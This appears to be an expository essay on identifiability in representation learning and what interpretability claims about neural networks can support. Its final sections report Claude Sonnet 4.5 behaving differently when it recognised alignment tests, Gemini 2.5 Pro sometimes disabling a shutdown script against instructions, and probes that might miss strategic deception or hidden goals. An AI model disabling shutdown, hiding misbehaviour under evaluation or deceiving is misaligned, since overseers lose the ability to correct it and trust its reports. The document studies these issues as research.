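Neighbouring frames of a video show nearly the same scene, and a learner can use this even without a recorded variable like u. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a network that learns to give related views similar representations instead of predicting one view's pixels from the other's. The network could do this perfectly by giving every input the same representation. LeJEPA, a recent version, prevents this by also pushing the distribution of its representations towards a standard Gaussian.

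Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain assumptions this training recovers the true latents up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that the latents are independent standard Gaussians and that a related view has latents

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. An unknown function turns z into the observation. The network has as many outputs as there are latents, and it minimises the average squared distance between the representations of the two views, subject to the Gaussian requirement.

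The proof depends on how strongly different functions of a latent correlate between the two views. If ρ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for z itself, 0.9², or 0.81, for a purely quadratic function such as z² − 1, and about 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Any output with mean 0 and variance 1 is a sum of such parts, and its correlation is an average of theirs, so only a linear function of the latents reaches 0.9. Once every output is linear, the Gaussian requirement leaves only rotations and reflections.

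The twisted Gaussian shows why both parts of the training are necessary. A twist of r radians at distance r from the origin leaves the distribution of the latents unchanged, but it moves the points (2, 0) and (2.2, 0) from 0.2 apart to 0.46 apart. A network that learned the twisted latents would therefore place related views farther apart than necessary. Klindt and colleagues trained networks on data scrambled by a similar twist and by three other nonlinear functions, and in each case recovered the latents up to rotation.

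In further tests with up to 1,024 latents, a linear formula recovered the true latents from the representation with an R² above 0.999. This supports the theorem, but the conditions were favourable. The encoder's architecture matched the function that scrambled the latents, and a linear formula applied directly to the scrambled data already reached an R² of about 0.75.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Let δ be the amount by which the squared distance between views exceeds its minimum, and let ε be the error in the covariance matrix of the representation. The average squared error in the latents, after the best rotation, is then at most

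D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.01, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.11. Small training failures therefore cause limited errors if the assumptions about the latents are true.

Klindt and colleagues prove that the Gaussian is the only distribution in a broad class that guarantees a linear result when the outputs need only be uncorrelated with equal variance. Under LeJEPA's stricter requirement that the outputs be Gaussian, this follows immediately, because rotating non-Gaussian latents cannot make them Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a latent still increases with it, but not linearly. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian sources are the ones that cannot be separated. The two results are compatible because LeJEPA leaves the rotation undetermined and uses the pairs to rule out nonlinear changes.

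Latents that change at different speeds cause another problem. Suppose the correlation between views is 0.99 for z₁ and 0.9 for z₂. A quadratic function of z₁ then has a correlation of 0.98, so it is more predictable than z₂. A method that required only uncorrelated outputs with equal variance would represent z₁ twice and leave out z₂.

Something similar may have happened in a test with images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, with ρ = 0.99, a linear formula recovered them with an R² of 0.95. When they instead used pairs of consecutive frames from an arm reaching for targets, the R² was 0.71 for one joint and about zero for the other. With frames eight steps apart, it was about 0.8 for both, but the joint angles still explained only half the variance in the representation. The reaching movements broke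 several assumptions at once, so the test does not show how much of the decline came from the non-Gaussian angles.

A rotated representation is good enough for some purposes. If a plan's score depends only on distances between states, rotation doesn't change the best sequence of actions. In the robot test, plans made with the Gaussian-trained representation scored about the same as plans made with the true joint angles, while the other representation led to longer paths.

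### Interventions on the causes

Intervening on the process that produces the data can reveal things that no amount of observation would. For example, the two coin-toss models of coloured squares fit the same pictures equally well, but one has latents for size and colour, while the other has latents for size and whether the colour matches the size (blue for small, red for large).

Now suppose an experimenter fixes one latent and leaves the other alone.

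| Latent the experimenter fixes | Squares that appear, half the time each |
|---|---|
| Size, in either model | Small blue and small red, or large blue and large red |
| Colour, in the size-and-colour model | Small blue and large blue, or small red and large red |
| Match, in the size-and-match model | Small blue and large red, or small red and large blue |

Suppose cutting off the supply of red paint produces small and large blue squares in equal numbers. The size-and-colour model can produce this result by fixing the colour latent, but the size-and-match model cannot produce it by fixing either of its latents.

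The conclusion depends on what counts as an intervention. The size-and-match model can also explain the all-blue squares if the experiment made the second latent depend on the first, so that small squares now always match and large ones never do. Researchers rule out this explanation by assuming that an intervention fixes a latent's value, or changes its distribution, without making it depend on the other latents. If this assumption is false, they can choose the wrong model. For example, the factory might start painting small squares blue and large ones red. Anyone who took this for an intervention on a single latent would choose the size-and-match model.

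The same method removes the rotational ambiguity in factor analysis. Before noise is added, the unrotated and rotated models of the two test scores both have the covariance matrix diag(4, 1). Fixing the first factor at its average leaves diag(0, 1) in the unrotated model, so only the second score varies. In the rotated model, both scores still vary, and each unit above average on the second test goes with two units below average on the first. The drop in the covariance matrix equals aaᵀ, where a is the list of the fixed factor's effects on the scores, so it determines those effects except for their overall sign. With n factors, n − 1 such interventions are enough, because the remaining covariance comes from the last factor.

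Interventions can also show which of two latents causes the other. Let z₁ be a fair coin and let z₂ copy it 90 per cent of the time. The reverse model, in which z₂ is a fair coin and z₁ copies it 90 per cent of the time, gives each combination of values the same probability as the first model does. If an experimenter sets z₁ to 1, z₂ is 1 in 90 per cent of cases under the first model but only 50 per cent under the second.

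Causal representation learning tries to recover latents of this kind, which respond predictably to interventions, from data such as images. Researchers don't always know which latents an intervention changes, since a drug, for instance, may affect several processes in a cell. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) builds on the iVAE and deals with this by assuming that each intervention affects only a few latents. An intervention with widespread effects would break that assumption.

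These experiments intervene on the process that generates the data, whereas intervening on a trained network's hidden values tests only how the network uses those values.

### Identifying distances instead of coordinates

Many users of latent-variable models never interpret individual coordinates. Biologists who map cells by gene activity, for example, often want to know which kinds of cell are close together. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, show that retraining such a model can produce similar clusters but quite different distances between them. They measure distances in a different way, which lets them identify the distances without labels, experiments or a restriction on the latents' distribution.

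Ordinary distances in latent space are arbitrary. The twist moves the points (1, 0) and (3, 0), which are 2 apart, to positions about 3.5 apart. But the adjusted decoder turns the new points into the same two pictures, and every path between the old points corresponds to a path between the new ones that produces the same series of pictures. The path's length, measured in the space of pictures, is therefore the same in both models.

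To calculate it, let J be the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at z. A small step dz in latent space changes the picture by J dz, so the length of the step is

√(dzᵀ JᵀJ dz).

The length of a path is the sum of these lengths, and the distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic. The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it carries a measure of distance back from data space to latent space. If two models have the same decoded surface, their decoders are two coordinate systems for it, like two maps of one island that use different projections. Distances, angles and volumes on the surface don't depend on the coordinate system, so they are identifiable.

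This distance differs from the straight-line distance between two pictures. When a white square with soft edges slides across a black picture, the straight-line distance in pixel values from the first picture stops growing once the square no longer overlaps its starting position, but the distance along the path keeps growing.

The theorem requires a smooth decoder that gives every latent value a different output, and whose output changes at a nonzero rate in every latent direction. The decoders compared must also produce the same surface. Normalising flows, which are generative models built from reversible steps, meet the requirement of distinct outputs, but ordinary VAEs may not. Syrota and colleagues also prove that straight-line distances in latent space are identifiable only if the decoded surface has no intrinsic curvature, which means it can bend like a sheet of paper but not like the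 surface of a ball.

The method was tested by training 30 models from different random starting points and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Each pair's variation was the standard deviation of its distance across the models, divided by the mean. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances, both in a small model of handwritten digits that met all the assumptions and in a VAE of celebrity faces whose decoder might have mapped different latents to the same output.

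The null hypothesis of the paper's significance test was that geodesic distances vary less, so the reported p-values of 1.00 mean only that the test did not reject this claim. The t-statistics, −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces, suggest strong evidence for it. They probably overstate that evidence somewhat, because every distance came from the same 30 models and the 100 pairs are not fully independent.

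The method replaces an assumption about the latents with a choice about how to measure the data. For example, measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale would change the distances by giving more weight to changes in the dark parts of a picture. Every model would still give the same distances as the others, and the data can't show which scale is right. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units that make the choice easier, and that stating it openly is an advantage. Geodesics also take much longer to compute than straight lines. And because the method has no preferred coordinates, it does not help much with questions about whether one latent is independent of another or causes it.

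### Latents that any good model must contain

Another approach asks which latents are safe to use even if someone else's model has completely different ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

Each agent's latent must also satisfy mediation, which means that the two observations are independent once the latent Λ is known:

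P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if hers also satisfies redundancy. This requires that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Suppose a factory packs squares in pairs that share a colour but have independent sizes, and X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the two squares in a pair. Colour is a natural latent, because either photograph shows it and nothing else connects the photographs. Suppose Alice's latent is the colour and Bob's is the batch of paint. Bob can work out the colour from the batch, because each batch has only one colour, but Alice can't work out the batch from the colour, because each colour comes in several batches.

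When the conditions hold exactly, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so the latent is identifiable up to an invertible relabelling of its values.

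Redundancy is also necessary. Bob can use all of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent can then be a function of his only if it is a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂. The result must still assume that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, because a constant latent would be a function of every variable.

The theorem allows small errors in both conditions. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess. The second batch gives information about the first only through the bias, so knowing the bias must leave at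 most 0.058 bits, and the actual figure is about 0.041. A model that contains the bias therefore nearly determines the majority, even though the majority is not a natural latent.

Several objections limit what the theorem can do for real models:

- **Natural latents may not exist.** An exact one exists only if some feature can be read from both observations and they are otherwise unrelated. If the two squares in a pair had the same colour only 90 per cent of the time, the second photograph would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first square's colour. Temperature is a better case, since separate regions of a gas in equilibrium all reveal nearly the same value. Things that people care about but cannot read from the available observations do not qualify.
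- **Agreement has to be exact.** The error bounds cover imperfect mediation and redundancy, but the two agents must still make identical predictions, which separately trained networks do not. They must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂.
- **The translation may be useless in practice.** If Bob's latent is the whole of X₁, translating it into Alice's latent means recognising the colour of a square in a photograph. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but the function could be as complicated as the unrestricted maps that fit any network to any algorithm.

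Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the observations. This is a reasonable conjecture about systems that have to limit how much they store, but the theorem does not establish it.

### What equal fit leaves unconfirmed

A proof of identifiability applies only to models that satisfy its assumptions. Transforming the latents and adjusting the decoder to compensate still produces models that fit the data exactly as well, but their latents usually violate those assumptions.

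| What researchers add | What becomes identifiable | An equally good alternative that the assumption excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A variable u that changes the latents' variances separately | Each latent, up to order, sign and scale | Latents z₁ and z₁ + z₂, correlated at every time |
| Related pairs, with Gaussian latents | The latents, up to a rotation or reflection | Latents z₁³ and z₂³ |
| Interventions on one latent at a time | In the test-score example, each factor up to order and sign | Latents that an intervention can make dependent on one another |
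| A measure of distance between observations | Distances, angles and volumes, but not coordinates | The same model with brightness on a logarithmic scale |
| Mediation and redundancy | The latent, up to a relabelling of its values | A model in which one photograph depends directly on the other |

Some assumptions have consequences that researchers can check. An iVAE's latents should be independent at each value of u, and LeJEPA's representations of related views should follow a joint Gaussian distribution with the same correlation in every direction. A failed check would show that an assumption was false or that training had gone wrong, but a successful one wouldn't rule out the alternatives in the table, since they predict the same observations. Klindt and colleagues write that whether real latents are Gaussian "is unknowable from observations alone", and that the same is true of the non-Gaussian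 sources assumed in ICA. Evidence for an assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how an experimenter altered a cell.

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data, where they know the true latents and can score how well a network recovered them. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, find that the standard scores can also mislead, because each makes its own assumptions. They studied three in detail:

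- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** This pairs each true latent with a learned one and averages the correlations, so it suits methods that claim to recover each latent separately.
- **R².** This measures how well a linear formula recovers the true latents, so it suits claims of identifiability up to a linear map.
- **DCI disentanglement.** This measures whether each learned variable helps to predict only one true latent.

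MCC can overstate how well a network has recovered the true latents when those latents are correlated. Suppose a network learns 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ have equal variance. The MCC is 0.89 if z₁ and z₂ are independent but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the network mixes them in the same way. In Joshi, Saulus and colleagues' tests, correlation alone raised the MCC of mixed representations to as high as 0.97.

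MCC also rises when a representation has many variables and the test has few examples. For m random variables and n examples, it is of the order of √(2 log m / n), which is about 0.43 for 10,000 variables and 100 examples. A representation that has lost nine of ten latents can still get a perfect DCI score, because each remaining variable predicts only one latent. R² was the most reliable of the three overall, but none of them shows whether a missing latent was redundant.

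Joshi, Saulus and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical circuit described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so a representation of temperature and current alone contains all the information. The usual scores still penalize it for omitting resistance and voltage, just as they would if the quantities were independent.

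The tests used representations that the researchers had constructed by hand, so the errors came from the scores and not from poor training. The tests do not measure how many published results are wrong. LeJEPA, for instance, uses R² appropriately, to support a claim about linear recovery. All of these scores require the true latents, so a biologist cannot use them to check whether a model of real cells has found the right ones.

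## What a claim about a learned representation can assert

Researchers who study a language model, like biologists who model real cells, have no true latents to check their claims against. They disagree about what a claim such as "this variable represents colour" can mean. Some hold that only predictions can be right or wrong. Others accept claims about hidden structure that go no further than the evidence, and some ask only that an explanation be useful. Still others think a representation has special status if different networks repeatedly learn it.

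### Is there a true model to find?

On the most sceptical view, there is no true model, and one set of latents is better than another only if it supports better predictions. Handwritten digits support this view. An image of a 7 exists because a person thought of the digit, moved a pen, let ink soak into paper and scanned it. A digit classifier models none of these steps and still works well. Even a ball's position is a summary, since people calculate its centre of mass from the positions of its particles. A sceptic can add that causes come before their effects, so latents that describe the ball at one moment can't have caused the pixels recorded at that moment.

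One objection is that some latents do behave like causes. A ball's position and velocity predict where it will be a moment later, while a single video frame doesn't predict the next frame. The ball's slightly earlier position can be the cause of what the camera records, because light takes a few nanoseconds to reach it. A summary such as the ball's position can also be a cause in the ordinary sense that changing it changes something else. If someone moves the ball ten centimetres to the left, the pixels change, however its particles are arranged.

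The sceptic also has to say which predictions count. Kepler's vicarious hypothesis gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to about 2′ but got the distances wrong, so whether it was an excellent model or a bad one depends on whether measurements other than longitude count. If "better prediction" includes new kinds of measurement and the results of interventions, the sceptical view is hard to distinguish from an ordinary belief in causes. It still holds for latents that fit every possible observation equally well, such as the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) in the coin simulation.

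### Claims that stop where the evidence stops

More generally, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues read an identifiability result as describing a class of structures that the available evidence can't separate, and they propose that claims cover only what those structures share. They compare latent variables to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry with different numbers. The size of the class depends on what an investigator can observe or change. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, no method can separate them using those texts, so a feature that follows both shouldn't be called "sentiment".

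Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort evidence with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations support claims about association, and interventions support claims about effects. Counterfactual claims, about what would have happened in one particular case, need the strongest evidence. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher replaces the activations in layer 5 with those from "The Colosseum is in", and the output changes to "Rome". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues count this as an intervention and argue that a counterfactual claim also requires a model of what stays fixed.

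That seems too strict for the narrowest counterfactual. A researcher can rerun a deterministic network on the same text with some activations replaced and see what it would have output with those replacements. But this doesn't show what the model would have output if it had represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, because the replacement activations may differ from the originals in many other ways.

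The larger difficulty is that nobody can list all the explanations of a language model that fit the evidence equally well. The advice to claim only what they all share is sound, but researchers can usually check a claim only against the explanations they have thought of.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues, who found thousands of explanations for tiny networks, consider whether having so many matters. An explanation may be good enough if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. They point out that classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions.

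The parallel is imperfect. Physicists can translate ordinary problems from one formulation into the other, and no experiment distinguishes the two, but two circuits that place an OR gate in different neurons predict different results when someone changes one of those neurons.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind now supports the pragmatic view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They recommend proxy tasks, which are objective tests that track progress towards a larger safety goal. In 2024 the team had judged sparse autoencoders mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, but later felt it had learned little from those scores. It learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that prediction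 mostly false.

Their leading example, which Nanda (2025) also used in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They could tell that the zero was misleading without a unique decomposition of the model. They would need more evidence to conclude that the rate outside tests is 8 per cent, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness. A change of that size to the activations might also cause some misbehaviour by itself, and researchers can check this by subtracting random directions of the same length.

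Joshi, Mueller and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues share this worry, and describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The two groups differ over whether theory can predict when a result will carry over or whether researchers have to find out by trying. For language models, trying looks more dependable at present, because the theorems rest on assumptions that nobody has confirmed for these models, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues leave it to future work to test their framework's predictions in advance.

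### Representations that keep turning up

A representation that separately trained networks all learn is unlikely to be an accident of one random seed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for whatever stays the same across seeds, tasks and model sizes, which may be more abstract than what researchers started with. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed. Claiming that an algorithm has recurred requires a rule for when two descriptions count as the same, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes one.

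A representation can also recur across models because they share a bias. In the test-score example, such a bias would lead every perfectly trained VAE to the same two abilities, regardless of what produced the scores.

Usefulness on new tasks is a different reason to call a representation privileged, and it depends on the tasks. In the coloured squares example, sorting squares by colour takes one latent in the size-and-colour model and two in the size-and-match model. These numbers are reversed when sorting squares by whether their colour matches their size. Colour seems the more natural variable because many everyday tasks, such as buying paint and following traffic lights, depend on colour and not on whether it matches size. That is a good reason to prefer colour, but it depends on people's uses and may not apply to a network trained for other uses.

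### What "represents" can mean

"The network represents X" can mean that someone can read X out of the network's internal values, that the network uses X, that it carries out a particular algorithm in which X is a variable, or that X exists in the world. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) divides claims about features into finer levels and cautions that one level doesn't necessarily imply another. For example, recovering a feature's exact direction doesn't establish how the network uses it.

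A claim that X is readable has to specify the decoder. *Use and usability* (2026) observes that, given a sufficiently complicated decoder, one could say the retina represents object identity. Researchers often use linear decoders to approximate what the next layer or brain area can pick up. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a layer can also carry information that no decoder can turn into a reliable answer. For example, a hidden value that matches the outcome of a fair coin flip 60 per cent of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information about the outcome, but the best possible decoder is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

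Showing that a network uses X requires an intervention, and deleting a component is a crude one. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that the damage after a deletion doesn't identify what information the component carried, because it also depends on how the rest of the system responds. When neuroscientists briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. Hu and colleagues compare this with language models, in which later components partly compensate for a deleted attention head. Copying activations between prompts that call for different computations is more informative, if it redirects the answer more than matched controls do.

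In the main analysis of *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue in the prompt changed the decisions of three models, and researchers could locate and recover information related to the cue inside them. But once the researchers subtracted the effect of a matched control, none of the tests found evidence that the models' decisions depended on that information. The paper concludes only that the models' use of the information is "not established", because other pathways might exist.

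To support a claim about an algorithm, researchers need interventions on which rival algorithms predict different results. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area are active. Each half might sustain this activity alone, keep a spare copy of it or depend on the other half. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Together, these results suggest that the halves are partly redundant and can restore each other. The first result alone would not have ruled out a third area restoring the activity.

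No experiment on a network can establish that X exists in the world. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses, which scientists must then test with new measurements or experiments, preferably without using the model.

### Which changes leave a claim true

Changing the coordinates of a network's layer can make a claim about how to change a variable false, even if a claim about how to read that variable stays true. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and the later layers use both. An equivalent network holds (h₁, h₁ + h₂) and has different later weights to compensate. A linear probe for h₁ has the weights (1, 0) in both networks. But to raise h₁ by 1 without changing h₂, a researcher must add (1, 0) in the first network and (1, 1) in the second. Adding (1, 0) in the second network would also lower h₂ by 1.

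So h₁ is readable and has an effect in both networks, but moving activations along the probe's direction changes h₁ alone only in the original network. This is one reason such an intervention may not have the intended effect, even when the probe is accurate.

How precisely a representation must be identified therefore depends on its use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes requires identifying the representation only up to an affine map. Steering may require identifying the group of dimensions that belongs to a concept, and editing a single item of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinates.

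The claim that Liu and colleagues' two-position orbit network "represents gravitational force" needs a correction. A planet's mass doesn't affect those orbits, so "force" can only mean acceleration.

| Strength | Rewritten sentence | Changes that leave it true |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | "On simulated orbits with GM = 1, a linear formula recovers the planet's acceleration from the network's internal values with an R² of about 0.999." | Any invertible affine map of those values |
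| Used | "Changing the encoded acceleration, with the encoded position held fixed, changes the predicted next position." | Any invertible map, if the intervention and the later weights change to match |
| Algorithm | "The network computes an acceleration of 1/r² towards the star and uses it to update the planet's position." | Moving the steps to other neurons, or any permitted map that preserves how they affect one another |
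| World | "The planets accelerate towards the star at 1/r²." | A change of units, or replacing the network with any other |

Liu and colleagues' probes support only the first sentence in the table. To test whether the network uses the acceleration, a researcher could take a planet at distance 1, where the acceleration is 1, and double the encoded value. With a time step of 0.2, the predicted position should move towards the star by 0.2² × 1, or 0.04. An acceleration of 2 normally occurs at a distance of 0.71, so if the edit had altered the encoded position by mistake, the prediction would move by 0.3 or more. The size of the shift would show which quantity the edit had changed.

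To test a claim about the algorithm, a researcher could insert an encoded acceleration that points away from the star, which never occurs in the training data. A network that adds acceleration to its estimate of the next position should then predict an outward shift of the right size. We would have no reason to expect that shift from a network that looks up stored examples or continues an ellipse. Changing the encoded distance r should also change the encoded acceleration in proportion to 1/r².

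Reading the simulation's code shows whether the last sentence is true of the simulated planets. For real planets, the evidence is the kind that persuaded astronomers of Newton's law, such as the discovery of Neptune. General relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, doesn't treat gravity as a force, but that doesn't affect whether a network trained on Newtonian orbits calculates a force.

### How papers word their claims

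Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also ran a pilot study comparing the wording of interpretability papers with their methods. They used language models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.5, to label 186 claims from 50 papers. For 53.5 per cent of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Usually, the paper had described an intervention in terms that suggest a unique mechanism, such as "the circuit". Counting such phrases as mere names lowers the overall figure to 47 per cent. In 23 cases the evidence was only observational, often from a probe, while the wording suggested a complete mechanism. The problem was as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

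These percentages are uncertain. When seven language models repeated the labelling under identical instructions, the share of mismatched claims ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The study's codebook also treats "encodes" as one of the strongest causal terms, whereas its accompanying checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a mere association. The study is better evidence that researchers haven't agreed on what "encodes" means than of how often they overclaim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues say that it doesn't measure whether the findings are correct.

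The checklist is useful all the same. It asks authors to:

- name the quantity they measured
- state what kind of evidence their method gives and what kind their claim needs
- strengthen the method or weaken the claim if the two don't match
- list the alternatives they haven't ruled out
- say what they varied to test robustness
- say where the result applies

A report in this form on the orbit probe would include the R², the kind of orbit, and the fact that nobody had intervened on the encoded acceleration. It would also include the caveats that the probe might be calculating acceleration from the predicted next position and that the result may not hold when the star's mass varies.

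### Reading a model's beliefs and goals

Safety researchers would like to read a model's beliefs or goals from its internal values, because its answers can be misleading. A probe that separates true statements from false ones with 99 per cent accuracy may track what the model takes to be true. But, like the probes that learned Alice's opinion, it may instead track something else, such as what most people believe or what the model expects a human rater to approve of. All three explanations predict that the probe will label "Paris is in France" as true. Their predictions differ when the model has worked out something that people don't know, which is when a researcher would most want to rely on the probe.

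Ordinary testing can easily miss a disagreement between two explanations. If they disagree on one input in a thousand, a thousand random tests have a 37 per cent chance of including no disagreements. It takes about 3,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Even then, a few disagreements would look like the errors that any probe makes. If the explanations differ only on a kind of input that the test set lacks, more tests from the same source won't help.

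Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a case in which changing the prompt distinguished between two explanations of a model's behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems in a computer terminal, with a warning that it would be shut down before it could finish them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The model may have been trying to preserve itself, or it may have faced two conflicting instructions and sometimes put the math first. Its written reasoning suggested a conflict, and when the researchers then stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

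This is good evidence that the model was confused in that setting, and it didn't require access to the model's internal values. It is weaker evidence about other settings, since a model that had the goal of avoiding shutdown might also comply if it inferred that it might be in a test.

The same approach applies to probes and circuits, and each check can miss something.

| Check | What would expose a wrong explanation | What it can miss |
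|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | Probes that agree on the test set disagree on new inputs | A bias that every run shares |
| Rival hypotheses | The probe follows popular belief on statements chosen because popular belief is wrong | A rival that nobody thought of |
| Interventions | Changing the supposed belief changes the word "true" in the answer but none of the model's later choices | Side effects of the edit, and other pathways that compensate |
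| New conditions | The result fails in another language, in a longer conversation or without signs of a test | Conditions that arise only in real use |

Researchers can run the check with several seeds without knowing the right answers. They can train ten probes on different samples of the labelled data, run them all on unlabelled conversations from real use, and examine those where the probes disagree. Retraining the language model itself would show only whether a goal is typical of that kind of training.

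Researchers can also practise on models with a known goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Success shows that a method can find a goal of that kind. A goal that arose unintentionally during ordinary training might be harder to find, because it might be less distinct or affect behaviour only in rare situations.

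Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin says Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Narrower findings can still be useful. If changing one internal direction reliably makes a model reveal a plan to deceive its users, its developers have reason to delay its release, even if they can't say exactly what the direction represents. If they search and find no such plan, they know only that their methods didn't find one.
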